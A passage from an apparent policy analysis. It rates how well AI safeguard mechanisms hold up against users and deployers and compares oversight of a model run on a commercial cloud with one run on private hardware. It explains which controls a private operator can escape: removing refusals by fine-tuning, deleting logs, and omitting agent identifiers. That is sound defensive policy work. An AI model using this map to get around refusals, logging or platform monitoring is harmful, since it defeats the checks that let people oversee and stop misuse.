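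Ansari then rated each mechanism against adversaries with low, medium or high capability in four roles: the model's developer, a deployer who runs it, a user who sends it requests, and someone who fine-tunes it. These are the numbers of mechanisms, out of twenty, that Ansari considered adequate against users and deployers:

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
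| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

A highly capable deployer, such as a state, can run a model on its own servers and ignore the controls that commercial platforms impose. Ansari rated seventeen mechanisms inadequate against such a deployer and three partly effective. Ansari included rate limiting among the three, reasoning that even a state would need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. That rating seems too high, since a state could carry out an attack from its own data centre without running a commercial service.

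A person who controls a model's parameters can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, but can't remove a filter or account limit that another company runs on its own servers.

The evidence behind these ratings is limited. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five, and the second rater was one step stricter on the other two. On a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, they scored 0.74 out of 1 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't. With so few mechanisms, changing one rating would shift the first figure by about 0.13.

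Nobody else checked Ansari's ratings of how well the mechanisms work against adversaries, so the finding about state deployers rests on one person's judgement. The main conclusion is still plausible because nearly all the mechanisms depend on a company that the state doesn't need to use. The individual counts are less reliable. Ansari also searched the companies' documents for keywords instead of reading them in full, and the Amazon evidence comes from one guide of about 4,800 pages.

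A model labelled "highly capable" can be small enough to run without the expensive equipment that a very large model needs. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter example takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on one well-equipped server, and common compression methods can shrink it to about a quarter of that size. A small criminal group could therefore avoid the same platform controls that a state could.

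### The example model on a cloud and on private hardware

Suppose one firm runs the example model with a browser and a coding environment on a commercial cloud. A second group downloads the same model and runs it with the same tools on a server in its own building. The rules discussed above would affect them very differently:

| Lever | Commercial cloud | Private hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for large companies | Apply to the original developer if it is big enough, but not to a small firm that adds tools | Apply to the developer in the same way, but it can't change or recall the copy |
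| Duties on downstream developers | The cloud company's records can help a regulator find the firm | The duties apply in theory, but the regulator may not know the group exists |
| Limits on access | The cloud company can refuse customers or close their accounts | None once the group has the parameters |
| Permissions and logs | The firm sets permissions, and the cloud company keeps separate records of usage | The group controls both and can delete the logs |
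| Agent identifiers | The cloud company could require one | The group can leave it out, though websites may then restrict the agent |
| Cloud oversight | Covers identity and computing use, and also content if the cloud company hosts the model | None |
| Measures that make society harder to harm | Work | Work |

In the cloud case, the regulator's best option is to act through the cloud company. The cloud company can suspend the firm quickly without the original developer's help, and it has some independent evidence of what happened. If the firm only rents chips, however, the cloud company may not notice anything until a victim complains.

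Suspending the firm's cloud account also has a limited effect if the model is open-weight. It interrupts an attack and may preserve evidence, but the firm can move to another cloud company or buy a server and download the parameters again. If the model existed only on its developer's servers, closing the firm's account with the developer would cut it off unless it could open another one.

### What remains on private hardware?

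If neither a platform nor the original developer can intervene, Ansari would fall back on controls built into chips or restrictions on their sale. These make more sense for training, which takes thousands of chips. To stop someone from running the example model, the controls would have to cover individual servers, including those already sold. They would also affect everyone who uses the same hardware for ordinary work.

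The group's agent can run code privately, but it usually has to search the web through another company's index, and that company can see the queries and block the account. The network that the agent attacks may also record what it does. Investigators can use these records, although many of the agent's searches would look like those of an ordinary programmer. Criminal law applies whether an attacker uses a cloud or a private server, but the police have to find the attacker before they can enforce it.

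The remaining approach is societal resilience, which means making it harder to cause serious harm and easier to recover from it. Goemans and colleagues give the example of the US government's AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen their orders. A model can help someone design a dangerous sequence, but they still have to obtain the physical material. Screening works the same way whether the model took $10^{23}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and whether or not it had a browser. However, the requirement doesn't cover buyers without federal funding.

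Ball and Ramakrishnan call for massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They expect defenders to need the most advanced models as well. In an early example, Google's Big Sleep agent found the SQLite flaw before the code was released. When software is already in use, somebody also has to install each fix. That can be slow and expensive for a hospital or water company with old equipment, and these organisations would pay much of the cost of protecting themselves from other people's AI systems.

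Governments also need to learn about attacks that no AI company can see. The UK AI Security Institute studies how people use AI in practice and looks for risks such as financial instability caused by autonomous agents. Ansari suggests borrowing from aviation, where independent bodies investigate accidents and reporting is separate from legal blame. A company attacked by the group with the private server could then report what the agent did without fearing that the report would be used as evidence of its poor security. Other possible targets could use the details to fix the same weakness, even if nobody identified the group or the model.
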